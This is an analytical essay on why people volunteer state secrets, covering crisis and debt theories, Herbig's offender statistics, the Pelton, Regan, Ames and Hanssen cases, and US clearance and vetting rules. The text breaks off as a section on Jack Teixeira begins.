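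Dolce pleaded guilty in 1988 to passing documents to South Africa. In court, his lawyer gave a different explanation from the one in the interview, saying that Dolce had acted from ideology and a long interest in the country. A defense lawyer has reasons to prefer one motive to another, and a grieving man can also have political sympathies. Still, Dolce isn't a clear case of personal crisis, though he would seem like one to someone who had read only the interview.

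### Do well-adjusted people volunteer?

Shaw and Sellers hold that normal, well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. Jordan Schoenherr, Kristoffer Lilja-Lolax and David Gioe take a different view in their model, Multiple Approach Paths to Insider Threat (MAP-IT), published in 2022 in CITRAP, a journal on insider threats. According to the editor's *Introduction to CITRAP's Inaugural Issue*, they argue that threats can arise from normal psychological processes as well as from pathology. The model distinguishes intentional, ambivalent and unintentional paths to harm, and divides the intentional path by whether motives are antisocial, asocial or prosocial.

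One such process is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with one another or with their own conduct. For example, an analyst who thinks of herself as loyal and decent may come to believe that her agency is doing something wrong. She can complain, resign, persuade herself that the policy is not so bad, or decide that her real loyalty is to someone else. If she shifts her loyalty, handing over secrets may come to feel like a duty. This kind of crisis, one of values, doesn't require a personality disorder or money problems.

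Ana Montes, a US defense intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba, is a possible example of a well-adjusted spy. Charney and Irvin list her among the spies who acted from ideology, and The Strategist's *Last of the 'true believers' or harbinger?* argues that it is too narrow to say that only "the venal and disturbed" now spy. Her convictions do not prove that she was well adjusted, but they mean that anyone who says she wasn't needs evidence other than the spying itself. Otherwise, the claim is true by definition. Wilder avoids this problem by leaving out people who spy for reasons of conscience.

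MAP-IT has its own weakness, because dissonance also operates after the act. Someone who has sold secrets for money has a strong incentive to believe afterward that he acted on principle. Jonathan Pollard said he resolved to help Israel after a memorial service for the US Marines killed in Beirut in 1983. During the same period, his supervisor was confronting him about lateness and unfinished work, his rent checks were bouncing, and a credit union had reported him for falling behind on a loan. Pollard may have been sincere about the Marines, but that explanation was also much more flattering than one based on his troubles with work and money. The cases presented with MAP-IT illustrate the model but do not test it against such alternatives.

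Distress may lead people to offer secrets in several different ways. Monica Whitty, in *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* (2021), found several pathways to an attack, and her types of insider include the show-off, the addict and the career criminal as well as the disgruntled employee. If there are several routes, the explanations conflict only when their supporters apply them to everyone.

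### Evidence that could separate the accounts

Self-reports alone cannot establish why someone offered secrets. Kampiles told the FBI he had wanted money, glamour and excitement. On another occasion he said that he was perhaps bitter about the job, but that in retrospect his motive was not very clear to him. He also said that a frank talk with someone outside his office might have stopped him, which puts part of the blame on the CIA. None of these statements is necessarily a lie, but a person who has been arrested wants a lighter sentence, sympathy or self-respect, and he may not know why he did it.

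Evidence from before the arrest is more useful, because the accounts make different predictions about it.

| Account | Expected before the offer | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Wilder | Lasting personality problems and an acute crisis | Assessors who know nothing of the spying rate volunteers much like their colleagues |
| Charney | A private sense of failure, perhaps with no outward trouble | Diaries from the time show contentment or cool calculation |
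| Thompson | A period of considering espionage and resisting it | The idea first appears on the day of the offer |
| Band and colleagues | Punishments followed by worse rule-breaking | Personnel files are clean until the offer |
| MAP-IT, prosocial path | A conflict of values that the person expresses at the time | Moral reasons appear only after the arrest |

Dated bank records, messages and personnel files could test several of these predictions, but researchers would need a comparison group. If two officers miss the same promotion or go through similar divorces, and only one offers secrets, the other's records can show whether the spy's despair was unusual for someone in that situation. Even with so few known spies, comparing a few dozen pairs might rule out some of the explanations, but researchers would have to read the private records of colleagues who had done nothing wrong.

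## How often does a crisis come before espionage?

Wilder holds that espionage requires a crisis, not just that it often follows one. An appendix to Herbig's study gives counts relevant to this claim. For all 209 offenders, coders recorded any triggers, along with any personal problems in the six months before the espionage began.

| Recorded event or problem | People | Share of 209 |
|---|---|---|
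| **Triggers** | | |
| Immediate financial crisis | 16 | 8% |
| Conflict at work or with another person | 16 | 8% |
| Separation or divorce | 5 | 2% |
| Threat to the person or their family | 2 | 1% |
| **Problems in the preceding six months** | | |
| Trouble with debt | 68 | 33% |
| Marital problems | 20 | 10% |
| Start of an extramarital affair | 20 | 10% |
| Separation or divorce | 19 | 9% |
| Death of a relative or close friend | 7 | 3% |

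The same person can appear in several rows, so adding the percentages would overstate the share who had any crisis. Someone with debts, a failing marriage and a lover appears in three rows, and the five people whose separation was a trigger appear again among the 19 below.

The four trigger rows contain 39 entries in total, so at most 39 of the 209 offenders (19%) had a recorded trigger. The rows for marital problems, affairs and separations contain 59 entries, which could belong to as few as 20 people or as many as 59, so between 10% and 28% of the offenders had at least one of these three troubles on record.

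Some rows apply only to certain offenders. Herbig has the marital status of 195 offenders, 116 of whom were married when they began spying. If all 20 people with marital problems were among those 116, counting only married offenders raises the share from 10% to about 17%.

Debt is by far the most common entry, but whether it sets spies apart depends on how many other people are in debt. Herbig also counted welcome changes, which are also stressors in the critical-path model. Eleven people had recently become engaged or married, ten had a new partner, and 13 had moved. New relationships account for 21 entries and separations for 19, so the record does not show that losing a partner was more common among these spies than finding one.

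### Missing entries and hindsight

The 3% for bereavement is the share of offenders for whom a published source reported a recent death in the family. Offenders counted as not bereaved if no source mentioned a death, so the true share could be much higher.

A later study from the same research center shows this problem clearly. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) examined 83 people who had taken Defense Department material without authorization and had pleaded guilty or been found guilty. When no source mentioned children, the researchers recorded the offender as childless, and 58 of the 83 ended up in that category. They found no case in which an event such as losing custody of a child contributed to the decision to take the material. Some of the 58 may have been parents in custody disputes that no newspaper reported.

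Hindsight pushes the figures up. After an arrest, reporters and investigators search the suspect's life for an explanation by interviewing former spouses, reading bank records and asking neighbors about quarrels. They don't examine the suspect's colleagues this way, though some may have similar troubles. People who know about the espionage also look for whatever came just before it, so they can end up calling an ordinary trouble a "trigger".

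These two errors are unlikely to cancel out. Missing information lowers the count for every kind of event, while hindsight mostly raises the count for events that seem to explain the espionage. A journalist writing about a spy will probably mention his debts and an affair, but may never learn that his grandmother had recently died. The order of the rows may therefore partly reflect what journalists find interesting.

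### Trouble at work

Studies of negative events at work report much higher figures. Shaw and Sellers cite a 2010 analysis in which 78% of insiders had experienced at least one such event before they communicated with a foreign government, and 92% had by the time they handed over controlled or classified information. The events included poor performance reviews, a stressful work environment and problems with other people.

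Both percentages come from a manuscript by Rhiannon Weaver, which Shaw and Sellers also rely on for the order of events along the critical path. Weaver calls the analysis preliminary in the title. Shaw and Sellers do not say how many cases it covered, and because the manuscript is unpublished, other researchers cannot easily check how Weaver defined a negative event.

The 78% figure is more relevant to volunteers, because they volunteer by making contact. The 92% also includes people whose first bad event came after that contact, too late to have prompted them to volunteer. In some of these cases the espionage may have caused the trouble, since someone secretly meeting a handler may become distracted, miss deadlines and get a poor review.

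The more basic difficulty is that nearly everyone who works for long enough has a bad review or a quarrel with a colleague. If an ordinary employee had a 20% chance of such an event each year (an invented figure), independent of other years, the chance of at least one in n years would be 1 − 0.8ⁿ, or 79% after seven years and 91% after eleven. Loyal employees with that much service would match Weaver's figures almost exactly. Her percentages would be informative only if loyal employees with similar lengths of service had clearly lower ones.

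Jaros and colleagues counted only events related to professional status, such as a demotion, a revoked clearance or a refused request for leave, and only if the event had contributed to the decision to take the material. They found 20 such cases among the 83, or 24%. Herbig's figure for conflict is lower still, at 8%, even though it includes conflicts outside work. It is lower because her coders counted a conflict only if it seemed to have set off the espionage.

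The share of insiders with trouble at work can be 8%, 24% or 78%, depending largely on how strong a link the researchers required between the trouble and the act. The 24% figure is probably the most useful for judging how often a setback at work matters, since it excludes routine bad reviews but doesn't require the setback to be the final trigger. It depends on public accounts of why people acted, and many of those accounts must originally come from the offenders. Two researchers coded each case separately and a third settled disagreements, which makes the coding more consistent but cannot correct a misleading source.

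Jaros and colleagues' results on private life are similar to Herbig's. Relationship trouble, such as divorce or adultery, contributed to the decision to spy in eight cases (10%), and a personal loss, such as a bankruptcy or a death, contributed in four (5%). This is weak confirmation because both studies use public reports on American cases from overlapping years, so many of the same people probably appear in both.

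### British cases and a larger collection

Whitty's *Developing a conceptual model for insider threat* covers 99 insider attacks in the United Kingdom and draws on interviews with investigators, security and personnel managers, line managers, and coworkers who had known the insider. A coworker may remember a bereavement or a change of mood that no newspaper reported. But the interviewees also knew the outcome, so the interviews reduce the problem of missing information more than the problem of hindsight.

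Any single percentage is also harder to interpret because Whitty found several pathways to an attack. A career criminal, one of the types in the study, does not need a crisis to steal. An addict may have been in trouble for years, with no particular event that an investigator could date to the months before the attack. If a third of insiders had a crisis, crises could matter a great deal on one pathway and hardly at all on the others. But the 99 cases are insider attacks in general, so the mix of pathways could be quite different among people who offer secrets to foreign governments. *The prince of insiders* (Whitty, Ruddy and colleagues, 2024) later applied the same approach to intellectual property theft.

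Britain's Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure published the government's Insider Data Collection Study in 2013. *Understanding insider threats*, a leaflet from the centre's successor, NPSA, uses the study to point out that people can join an organization with no malicious intent and change their loyalties later. The American evidence is consistent with this. For 74 of their 83 offenders, Jaros and colleagues found no sign that the person had chosen a job in order to take material from it.

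The change in loyalty came during employment, as the critical-path model predicts. A crisis did not necessarily cause it, because a friend's persuasion or a growing dislike of government policy can also shift an employee's loyalties.

OffSeq's *Inside the Data on Insider Threats* describes a more recent and much larger collection, for which the security analyst Michael Robinson spent 14 months going through legal filings. He analyzed more than 1,000 cases of malicious insiders, looking at who they were, their motives and their methods. That is enough for statistics that Herbig's 209 cases could not support. But legal filings may be a poor source on private troubles. A prosecutor has to prove what the defendant took and how, and a divorce or a death may come up only if the defense raises it to win a lighter sentence. If the filings omit these events, having more cases would make the estimate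 more precise but not more accurate.

### Volunteers compared with recruits

If volunteers act when their lives go wrong, and recruits act when an intelligence officer decides to ask, then volunteers should have more crises than recruits just before they begin spying. Jaros and colleagues identified 47 volunteers and 24 recruits but did not compare the two groups' life events. Herbig does not compare them either, although her database records how each person began and what troubles they had.

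Recruits would make a good comparison group because the authorities caught them too, and reporters searched their lives for explanations as well. Hindsight should therefore inflate the figures for recruits and volunteers by a similar amount. If recent separations or demotions were still much more common among volunteers, hindsight would be a poor explanation for the difference.

The small numbers would be a problem, though. Suppose all 20 of the work-related events that Jaros and colleagues found had happened to volunteers or recruits, and the two groups were equally prone to them. About 13 of the events would then have happened to volunteers, because they outnumber recruits. A count of 15 might look like support for the crisis theory but could easily arise by chance.

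Finding no difference between volunteers and recruits would also be ambiguous. Recruiters look for people in trouble, so recruits may have had as many crises as volunteers, and both groups may have had far more than their loyal colleagues.

### A comparison with loyal colleagues

None of these studies compares spies with similar colleagues who never spied. A fair comparison would require researchers to search the colleagues' lives over the same six months just as thoroughly. Simple arithmetic on Herbig's figures can still give some idea of what they might find.

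Spies should lose family and friends at least as often as other people do, since planning to sell secrets doesn't make those deaths less likely, and more often if grief helps push people into espionage. Herbig records seven bereavements among 209 people over six months, or about one per person every 15 years. Most adults lose a grandparent, parent, other relative or close friend more often than that.

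The likely explanation is that the sources missed many deaths. If 10% of ordinary employees lose someone close in any six months (again an invented figure), then Herbig's sources recorded only about a third of the spies' bereavements. Tripling all her other figures to compensate would be wrong, because newspapers are much more likely to report an affair than a bereavement.

The figure for separation and divorce looks too high. Nineteen of 209 people in six months is equivalent to about 18% a year. At that rate, half of all couples would break up within three and a half years, and the rate among people with partners was higher still, because the 209 include people without one. Taken at face value, the figure suggests that relationships failed unusually often just before the espionage began.

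Another of Herbig's figures raises doubts about this. Among the 195 people whose marital status she knows, 21 were separated or divorced when they started spying. People can stay in that category for years, so it would be odd if nearly all 21 had entered it in the previous six months. Some of the 19 may have been unmarried people who had broken up with a partner, which Herbig's wording allows. Others may have been going through divorces that began much earlier, in which case the six-month figure is too high.

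The share of spies who were separated or divorced when they began spying rose from 6% before 1980 to 11% in the 1980s and 15% from 1990 on. Herbig links this rise to the growth of divorce in American society. The latest group was also older. About half were at least 40 when they started, compared with about a quarter of each earlier group, and older people have had more time to marry and divorce. Comparing spies with younger colleagues, or with colleagues from another decade, could therefore make an ordinary divorce rate look like a warning sign.

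Setbacks at work would be the easiest events to compare fairly. A demotion or a suspended clearance leaves a dated entry in an employee's file, even if the employee is never arrested, so an agency could count these events among its known spies and their colleagues without relying on newspapers. Jaros and colleagues recommend that future studies use personnel and investigative files, although they expect only restricted audiences would see the results.

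## Does debt drive people to sell secrets?

Debt trouble was the most common problem Herbig's coders recorded in the months before Americans began spying, at 33%. People use figures like this to support three claims. The first is that debt is a motive, meaning that people sell secrets to pay what they owe. The second is that debt is a trigger, meaning that a bankruptcy or unpaid bill explains why someone acted when he did. The third is that the spy wants money as a sign of success, which could be true of someone who owes nothing.

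If debt is a volunteer's motive, the price he asks should be related to the amount he owes. If debt is the trigger, he should make the offer soon after his finances change. If he wants money as proof of success, he should ask for much more than he owes and compare himself with people who have more. Enough detail about the finances of two volunteers, Ronald Pelton and Brian Regan, came out in court to check these predictions.

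### Ronald Pelton's bankruptcy

Pelton worked for 14 years at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. NSA's *A Spy Like Us* traces his money troubles to a failed attempt to build an expensive new home for his family in Maryland, which left him bankrupt in April 1979. *FBI Says Spy Suspect Admits Selling Data* (Schmidt, 1985) reports that he listed debts of $64,650, including two mortgages and credit card bills. He was earning $24,500 a year and had $6.80 in cash and $8 in a checking account. His other assets included four old cars, a bowling ball and a razor.

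He resigned two months after the bankruptcy and spent the next six months moving from job to job. On January 14, 1980, he telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington and went there the next day. By the NSA's dates, he made his offer about nine months after the bankruptcy and seven months after he gave up his salary.

Schmidt, citing the FBI, reports that Pelton made his offer only four months after his bankruptcy. That would put the bankruptcy in about September 1979, after Pelton had left the agency. But according to Time's *Spilling Some Very Big Beans* (1986), an FBI agent testified at the trial that Pelton quit because he realized the bankruptcy would make him a security risk. The nine-month interval fits that testimony and is probably correct.

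Pelton quit a job with a steady salary because he expected the NSA to hold his bankruptcy against him. The agency did not know about his troubles, so it had no chance to tell him otherwise. Bankruptcy usually cancels some debts or spreads out the payments, so by January 1980 he may have been more worried about having no reliable income than about the old bills. He may have sold secrets to escape the poverty that followed his bankruptcy, although the prosecutor told the jury that he was trying to escape the bankruptcy itself, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Agent testifies against accused spy*.

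Pelton gave much the same explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Questioning of Spy Suspect Recalled* (1986), FBI agent David Faulkner testified that Pelton said people do "crazy things" when they are broke and desperate and their families can barely survive. The agents had not taped the interview, and Pelton had reason to make himself sympathetic because he thought the FBI wanted him as a double agent. But his bankruptcy and lack of steady work support what he said.

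A trigger is harder to identify. Faulkner testified that Pelton decided "almost spontaneously", and none of these accounts mentions a bill or a lost job that would explain why he called that week. The call also did not quickly relieve his debts. The Soviets paid him $35,000 in all, plus expenses. The $35,000 equaled about 17 months of his old salary and roughly half the debts he had listed. He collected $2,000 of it from a hidden magnetic box in late 1980, most of a year after his first visit.

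### Brian Regan's $13 million

Regan was an Air Force master sergeant with four children. From 1995 he worked at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites. According to the indictment filed in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia (2002), his scheme had begun by January 1999, when he was searching a classified network for secrets about Iraq and Libya that had nothing to do with his job. Between 1999 and 2001 he drafted a letter to Saddam Hussein offering to spy for Iraq, and he wrote a nearly identical one to Muammar Qadhafi of Libya.

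The FBI arrested him on August 23, 2001, as he was about to fly to Switzerland carrying the coded coordinates of missile sites and the addresses of Chinese and Iraqi diplomatic offices. A jury convicted him of two counts of attempted espionage and one of gathering defense information, and acquitted him of another count. According to The Washington Times (2003), he received a life sentence without parole under an agreement that let his wife keep his military pension.

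In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Steven Carr put Regan's consumer debts at $53,000 in February 2001. When Regan was arrested six months later, he owed almost $117,000 on credit cards, according to the Deseret News' *Jury begins deliberations in spy case*. His debts may have more than doubled in that time, or the February check may have missed some accounts. Either way, both figures date from at least two years after he began his searches, so we can't tell from them how long he had been in debt before he decided to spy, or even whether the debt came first. Some of it may have built up while he was expecting to become rich.

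Regan's price had little to do with what he owed. He demanded $13 million, about 111 times his card debts at the time of his arrest, plus $3 million to $5 million for each later package. Even the trial purchase he offered for $1 million was more than eight times those debts. He argued that he was risking his life and that film stars and athletes earned tens of millions of dollars a year for "trivial" contributions. He also complained that he deserved more than the small pension he would receive.

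Regan wrote the letter before his arrest, so he was not trying to win sympathy from a judge. It was still a sales pitch, and he falsely claimed in it to work for the CIA. A seller may also ask for far more than he needs because he thinks the buyer can pay. But the comparison with film stars suggests he felt underpaid as well as short of money.

The government described his motive in two ways, which could both be true. In the Department of Justice's *Deputy Attorney General Transcript* (2002), officials accused him of trying to enrich himself. At the trial, the lead prosecutor told jurors that $116,000 in card debt had put him under stress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accused Veteran Said to Be ‘Playing Spy’*. His lawyers answered that his new job with a contractor, his pension and his wife's nursing career would soon have turned the family's finances around. If they were right, debt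 is a weaker explanation for why he was still pursuing the scheme in August 2001.

Retirement is a likelier trigger than debt, at least for Regan's decision to make contact. Carr describes a package of classified documents and coded messages that had reached an unnamed country by the fall of 2000. It included an email address that someone had opened on August 3, 2000, the month Regan retired from the Air Force. If Regan sent the package, he moved from collecting secrets to offering them just as a pension he resented was replacing his salary.

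### Ames and the meaning of money

Aldrich Ames ostensibly spied because he needed $50,000 to pay his debts, the same sum he charged the Soviets in his first deal. In later interviews he said he had done it for the money, but because the money showed that he "was not a failure". Herbig takes the remark from work by the psychologist Terence Thompson.

A month after the first deal, Ames volunteered far more information than he had sold, although he had already been paid the sum he said he needed. The fear of failure he later cited accounts for this in a way that his debt does not. But he cited it after his arrest, when it may have seemed a more respectable motive than greed. The two explanations also overlap, since a man who cannot pay his bills may feel like a failure.

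In *The Insider Espionage Threat*, Heuer argues that many people who spy for money have emotional needs more pressing than their financial ones. Thompson accepts that money often stands for status or power, but he also describes spies who simply need cash urgently and cannot wait or plan a lawful way out. Pelton fits this second description fairly well, while Regan, who talked about athletes' pay, fits the first.

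In Herbig's figures, at least half of the people who spied partly for money had no reported trouble with debt. Across her three periods, money was at least one motive for 136 of the 209 offenders (65%), but only 68 offenders had reported debt trouble. Some of the others must have had debts that no newspaper mentioned, but many debts would have to be missing to account for such a large difference.

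Debt was also seldom recorded as the trigger. In 16 cases, her coders found an immediate financial crisis that seemed to set off the espionage, so at least 52 of the 68 people with debt trouble had no such crisis on record. Many of them may have been in debt for some time before they decided to spy.

### Are spies more often in debt than other people?

A likelihood ratio can show whether the 33% is high. It divides the share of spies who have a sign by the share of everyone else who has it:

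likelihood ratio = share of spies in debt trouble ÷ share of non-spies in debt trouble

A ratio of 1 means the sign is equally common in both groups, so it doesn't help identify spies. If the ratio is 3, finding the sign triples the odds that someone is a spy, although those odds may still be tiny.

Debt in collections is a convenient measure for the general population. A debt goes into collections when the lender stops ordinary billing and passes it to a collector. Caroline Ratcliffe and colleagues at the Urban Institute, a research organization, found in *Delinquent Debt in America* (2014) that 35% of American adults with credit files had such a debt on record in 2013. By the early 2020s, the institute put the share at roughly a quarter. Credit bureaus removed many medical debts from credit reports in 2022 and 2023, so the share can also fall without anyone owing less.

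| Comparison group | Share in debt trouble | Likelihood ratio for spies |
|---|---|---|
| US adults with credit files, 2013 | 35% | 0.9 |
| US adults with credit files, early 2020s | about 25% | 1.3 |
| Cleared employees (invented figure) | 10% | 3.3 |

Spies were slightly less likely than other Americans to be in debt trouble by the 2013 figure, and somewhat more likely by the later one. Neither result means much, because the spy and national figures count different things. An unpaid $80 phone bill can put someone in the national figure, but no journalist would call it debt trouble. Someone who owes $100,000 on credit cards but makes every minimum payment has no debt in collections, so the national figure might not have included Regan.

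The periods differ as well. Herbig's coders looked for trouble in the six months before the espionage began, whereas a collection account can stay on a credit report for seven years. Her cases also go back to 1947, when far fewer Americans had credit cards.

The largest problem is the comparison group. The general population includes many people who are poor or out of work, while most cleared employees have a regular salary and have passed a financial check, so they should have fewer debts in collections. If 10% of them had such debts, the ratio would be above 3, and debt would be a useful, though weak, warning sign. Agencies that run credit checks on their employees could calculate the real figure.

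Even a high ratio would not show that debt leads people to spy. An impulsive person may be more likely both to run up debts and to sell secrets, in which case paying off the debts would do little to reduce the risk.

### Does losing money make people break rules?

Researchers can separate the effect of debt from the debtor's character only by studying financial losses that people did not bring on themselves. Nobody can run such a study on spies, but economists have studied other kinds of misconduct this way.

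In *Real Estate Shocks and Financial Advisor Misconduct* (2021), Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Tyson Van Alfen studied American financial advisers whose homes had changed in value. They compared each adviser's record with the same adviser's record in other years, and with the records of others who worked at the same firm and lived in the same ZIP code. An adviser who was dishonest throughout, a scandal at one firm or a slump in one neighborhood would therefore not create a false result.

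Advisers committed more misconduct when their home values did worse. The pattern also held for clients in other states, which suggests that it wasn't just nearby clients losing money in the same slump and complaining more. It was stronger among advisers whose careers would suffer less if they were caught.

This is the more relevant of the two studies to espionage, because financial advisers are also trusted insiders who can exploit their access without finding an accomplice. The result about careers recalls Pelton, who had already given up his career when he called the embassy. But an adviser who overcharges a client can tell himself that it is ordinary business, and he risks a fine or his license, whereas a spy has to approach a foreign government and risk life in prison. A financial loss that makes misconduct by advisers more common might have no measurable effect on espionage. A fall in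 the value of a home also differs from being unable to pay a bill.

Billur Aksoy and Marco Palma, in *The Effects of Scarcity on Cheating and In-Group Favoritism* (2019), got a different result with coffee farmers in a Guatemalan village. The farmers have little money before the harvest and much more after it. In both seasons, the researchers let them earn more by misreporting a private die roll. Nobody could tell whether a particular farmer had lied, but the researchers could compare the reports with what honest reporting would produce. The farmers cheated a good deal to benefit themselves in both seasons, and scarcity made no clear difference.

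The study is evidence against the idea that need by itself makes people dishonest. It applies less well to espionage, because the lie was small, safe and hurt nobody in particular. The farmers also knew that the lean months would end, and their neighbors were going through them too. Pelton's bankruptcy was unexpected, his employer did not know about it, and he could not count on relief as the farmers could at harvest. If Charney is right that a private sense of failure is what makes a setback dangerous, a shortage that the whole village expects every year should do little harm.

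The two studies make it plausible that an unexpected financial loss leads some insiders to break rules. They are not enough to estimate how many more people would sell secrets if, say, twice as many cleared employees fell into debt.

### How clearance rules treat debt

The American guidelines for granting clearances, which the Director of National Intelligence issued in their current form in December 2016, give two reasons for concern about a person's finances. Someone who fails to pay debts may lack self-control or be unwilling to follow rules, and someone who is financially overextended is at greater risk of doing something illegal to get money. The first reason treats debt as evidence of character and the second as a source of pressure, so the guidelines can be applied without deciding which explanation is correct.

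The warning signs include being unable or unwilling to pay debts, spending beyond one's means, failing to file tax returns, and having unexplained wealth. None automatically disqualifies a person. Officials consider whether the trouble came from something largely outside the person's control, such as a divorce, a medical emergency or a lost job, and whether the person then acted responsibly. Repaying creditors or getting financial counseling also helps.

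Under these rules, Pelton's bankruptcy would not necessarily have ended his career, although an official might have asked why he had taken on a house he could not afford. His resignation shows how a rule about debt can do harm if employees believe it is stricter than it is. Someone who expects to lose his clearance has a reason to hide the problem or leave, and by leaving, Pelton lost the income he needed to recover.

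Separate rules, in force since June 2017, require people with clearances to report a bankruptcy or a debt more than 120 days overdue, but they rely on employees to come forward. For most of the period Herbig covers, an employee who kept quiet could expect years to pass before anyone checked, because full reinvestigations usually came every five years for a Top Secret clearance and every ten for a Secret one.

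Automated checks, which the government calls continuous vetting, shorten that wait. Computers regularly check cleared employees against credit, criminal and other records and send an alert when something new appears. An official then confirms that the record belongs to the right person and decides whether it is serious enough to pursue. The Defense Department announced in October 2021 that it had enrolled all its cleared personnel, about 3.6 million people.

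An agency can learn little about espionage from the number of alerts such a system produces. A useful evaluation would need to report how many alerts were correct, how many involved debts the employee had already disclosed, and what happened to those employees afterwards. Even then, the agency could hardly tell whether the checks had prevented any espionage, because espionage is so rare.

Pelton's bankruptcy was in court records, and a modern system would probably have found it before he resigned. Regan's card balances would have appeared in a credit report, but they would have set off an alert only if the system looked for large balances as well as missed payments. His complaint about his pension and his envy of film stars would not have appeared in a credit report.

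## Why were the warning signs missed?

Colleagues often know what a credit report leaves out, such as who drinks at lunch or whose marriage has just ended. Official reviewers established what people around each offender had known, and what they had done about it, in three damaging American cases: Aldrich Ames of the CIA, Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Jack Teixeira of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. Ames and Hanssen volunteered secrets to Moscow. Teixeira leaked them to an online group rather than a state, but his colleagues faced the same choice about whether to report him.

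If a warning sign appears before the insider first offers secrets, the employer has a chance to prevent the espionage. Sudden wealth usually appears afterwards, when the employer can only cut the spying short.

### Aldrich Ames

Ames separated from his first wife in October 1983. He agreed to pay her $12,600 in installments and to take on $33,350 of credit card and other debts, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994). The total, $45,950, was slightly less than the $50,000 he asked the Soviets for in April 1985. Nobody at the CIA appears to have known how much he owed.

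Ames's supervisors knew far more about his drinking. In Mexico City he got into a loud, drunken argument with a Cuban official at an embassy reception. After a traffic accident there, he was too drunk to recognize the embassy officer who had come to help him. One supervisor recommended that headquarters assess him for alcohol abuse. He had one counseling session and denied having a problem. He then ran the branch that checked the CIA's Soviet operations for security problems, under new supervisors who had not heard about the incidents in Mexico City.

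Colleagues also knew about Ames's affair with Rosario Casas, a Colombian diplomat whom the CIA was paying as a source. The rules required him to report it, and he did so late. When he announced that he would marry her, the CIA's counterintelligence staff recommended moving him to a less sensitive job. The head of operations agreed, but nobody moved him. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the recommendation came in February 1985, two months before Ames walked into the Soviet embassy. Transferring him was probably the CIA's best chance to limit the damage. He would still have known the secrets he had already learned, but he might not have had access to the documents he handed over that June, which identified more than ten important sources.

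The signs became much more obvious once the Soviets were paying Ames. In Rome, where he worked from 1986 to 1989, one colleague knew the couple's telephone bills were $5,000 a month, and a supervisor recalled that Ames was drunk about three times a week. The local security officer raised both the spending and the drinking with the senior CIA officer in Rome. But Ames had let people believe that Rosario came from a rich family, and the matter went no further. Back in Virginia in August 1989, he paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000.

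A colleague who knew that Rosario's family was not rich reported him that November. The financial inquiry that followed took years.

| Date | Step in the inquiry |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | The colleague reports that Ames is living beyond his means |
| January 1990 | The Treasury reports three large cash transactions, and the investigator leaves for a two-month course |
| December 1990 | The investigator asks for a background check and a polygraph (lie detector) test |
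| April 1991 | Ames passes the polygraph at a second session |
| July 1991 | A CIA officer in Bogotá reports that Rosario's family is well connected and financially stable |
| June 1992 | The CIA asks banks and card companies for his records |
| August 1992 | Investigators match his deposits to his meetings with a Soviet official |
| February 1994 | The FBI arrests him |

After the tip about Ames, the CIA took 31 months to ask for his bank records. It already had the legal power to request them in 1989, but security officials later said they had not known this. Only one junior investigator was working on leads about CIA employees, and nobody took over the Ames inquiry while he was away on a course. When he came back, his superiors assigned him other leads.

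The background investigators and the polygraph examiner should have shared their findings. Coworkers told the investigators that Ames had bought his house with cash and was living expensively, but the report arrived on the day of the first polygraph session and the examiner did not see it. Ames had prepared a notarized letter that made the house look like a gift from his mother-in-law, but he said nobody ever asked him where the money came from.

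The committee blamed a bureaucracy that was "excessively tolerant" of misconduct. In its view, an officer who had been through training, a polygraph and an overseas posting became a "member of the club" whose fitness nobody questioned again. Ames never received an official reprimand in 31 years. The committee thought it unfair to blame only the investigator, and it held the men who had run the agency ultimately responsible. The CIA's inspector general had recommended holding 23 people accountable. The director reprimanded 11, seven of whom had already retired, and fired or demoted nobody.

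### Robert Hanssen

Hanssen showed his colleagues few signs of personal trouble. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), they saw him as a devout Catholic and father of six who did not drink heavily, gamble or spend ostentatiously. But they also saw that he was careless with secrets. In the late 1980s he disclosed sensitive information to a Soviet defector he was debriefing. Colleagues tried informally to limit what he could see, and someone told a supervisor, but nobody made a written record.

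A few years later he broke into the computer files of colleagues and superiors, then reported the break-in himself, saying he had done it to show that security was weak. His managers believed him. Later, FBI technicians found that he had tried to install password-breaking software on his office computer. He said he had wanted to connect a color printer, and he was not punished.

In 1981 Robert Hanssen's wife caught him in the basement with a message from Soviet military intelligence, and he played down what he had done. In August 1990 her brother Mark Wauck, who was also an FBI agent, heard that she had found $5,000 in unexplained cash in a drawer. Wauck reported this and other suspicions to a supervisor in Chicago. The two men later remembered the conversation very differently, but the inspector general concluded that the supervisor had heard enough to follow up. The supervisor dismissed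 the report, partly because no procedure required him to pass it on.

Hanssen may have had crises that the FBI did not see. In July 1993 he approached a Russian officer in a parking garage, the day after his father died and the same day he asked his mother for $10,000. He told the inspector general's team that he did not remember the two events being so close together. When he volunteered again in 1999, his finances were the worst they had ever been. The FBI never asked him to fill out a detailed financial disclosure form or take a polygraph, and it reinvestigated his background once in 25 years.

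The FBI punished Robert Hanssen once, with a letter of censure and a five-day suspension after a physical altercation with a female employee. His superiors later moved him to a liaison job at the State Department, where he had a few hours of work a day. Nobody evaluated his performance there for six years. He had a computer connected to the FBI's case files, and he regularly searched them for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. The system could record such searches, but the FBI reviewed the records only after an allegation of wrongdoing.

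The inspector general blamed decades of neglect and a security program "based on trust", rather than any individual or small group. The FBI had also been reluctant to suspect its own staff. It spent years investigating a CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes and never opened even a preliminary inquiry into an FBI employee as part of that search. The inspector general recommended a permanent unit to look for spies inside the FBI and a central file for adverse information about employees. GCN (2007) reports that a follow-up review in September 2007 found that the FBI had improved the security of its systems but had not finished the work.

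Hanssen told investigators that he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great. He had an interest in blaming the FBI, but his searches for his own name show that he did worry about getting caught. Yet in the garage he told a Russian officer, face to face, that he was an FBI agent who had spied before, which suggests that the worry did not always restrain him. If Wilder is right that people in a crisis think only of the immediate problem, the threat of detection may deter them least when they are most likely to volunteer.

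### Jack Teixeira

Teixeira was 21 when the FBI arrested him in April 2023 for sharing top-secret information, some of it about the war in Ukraine, with other users of the chat platform Discord. He pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

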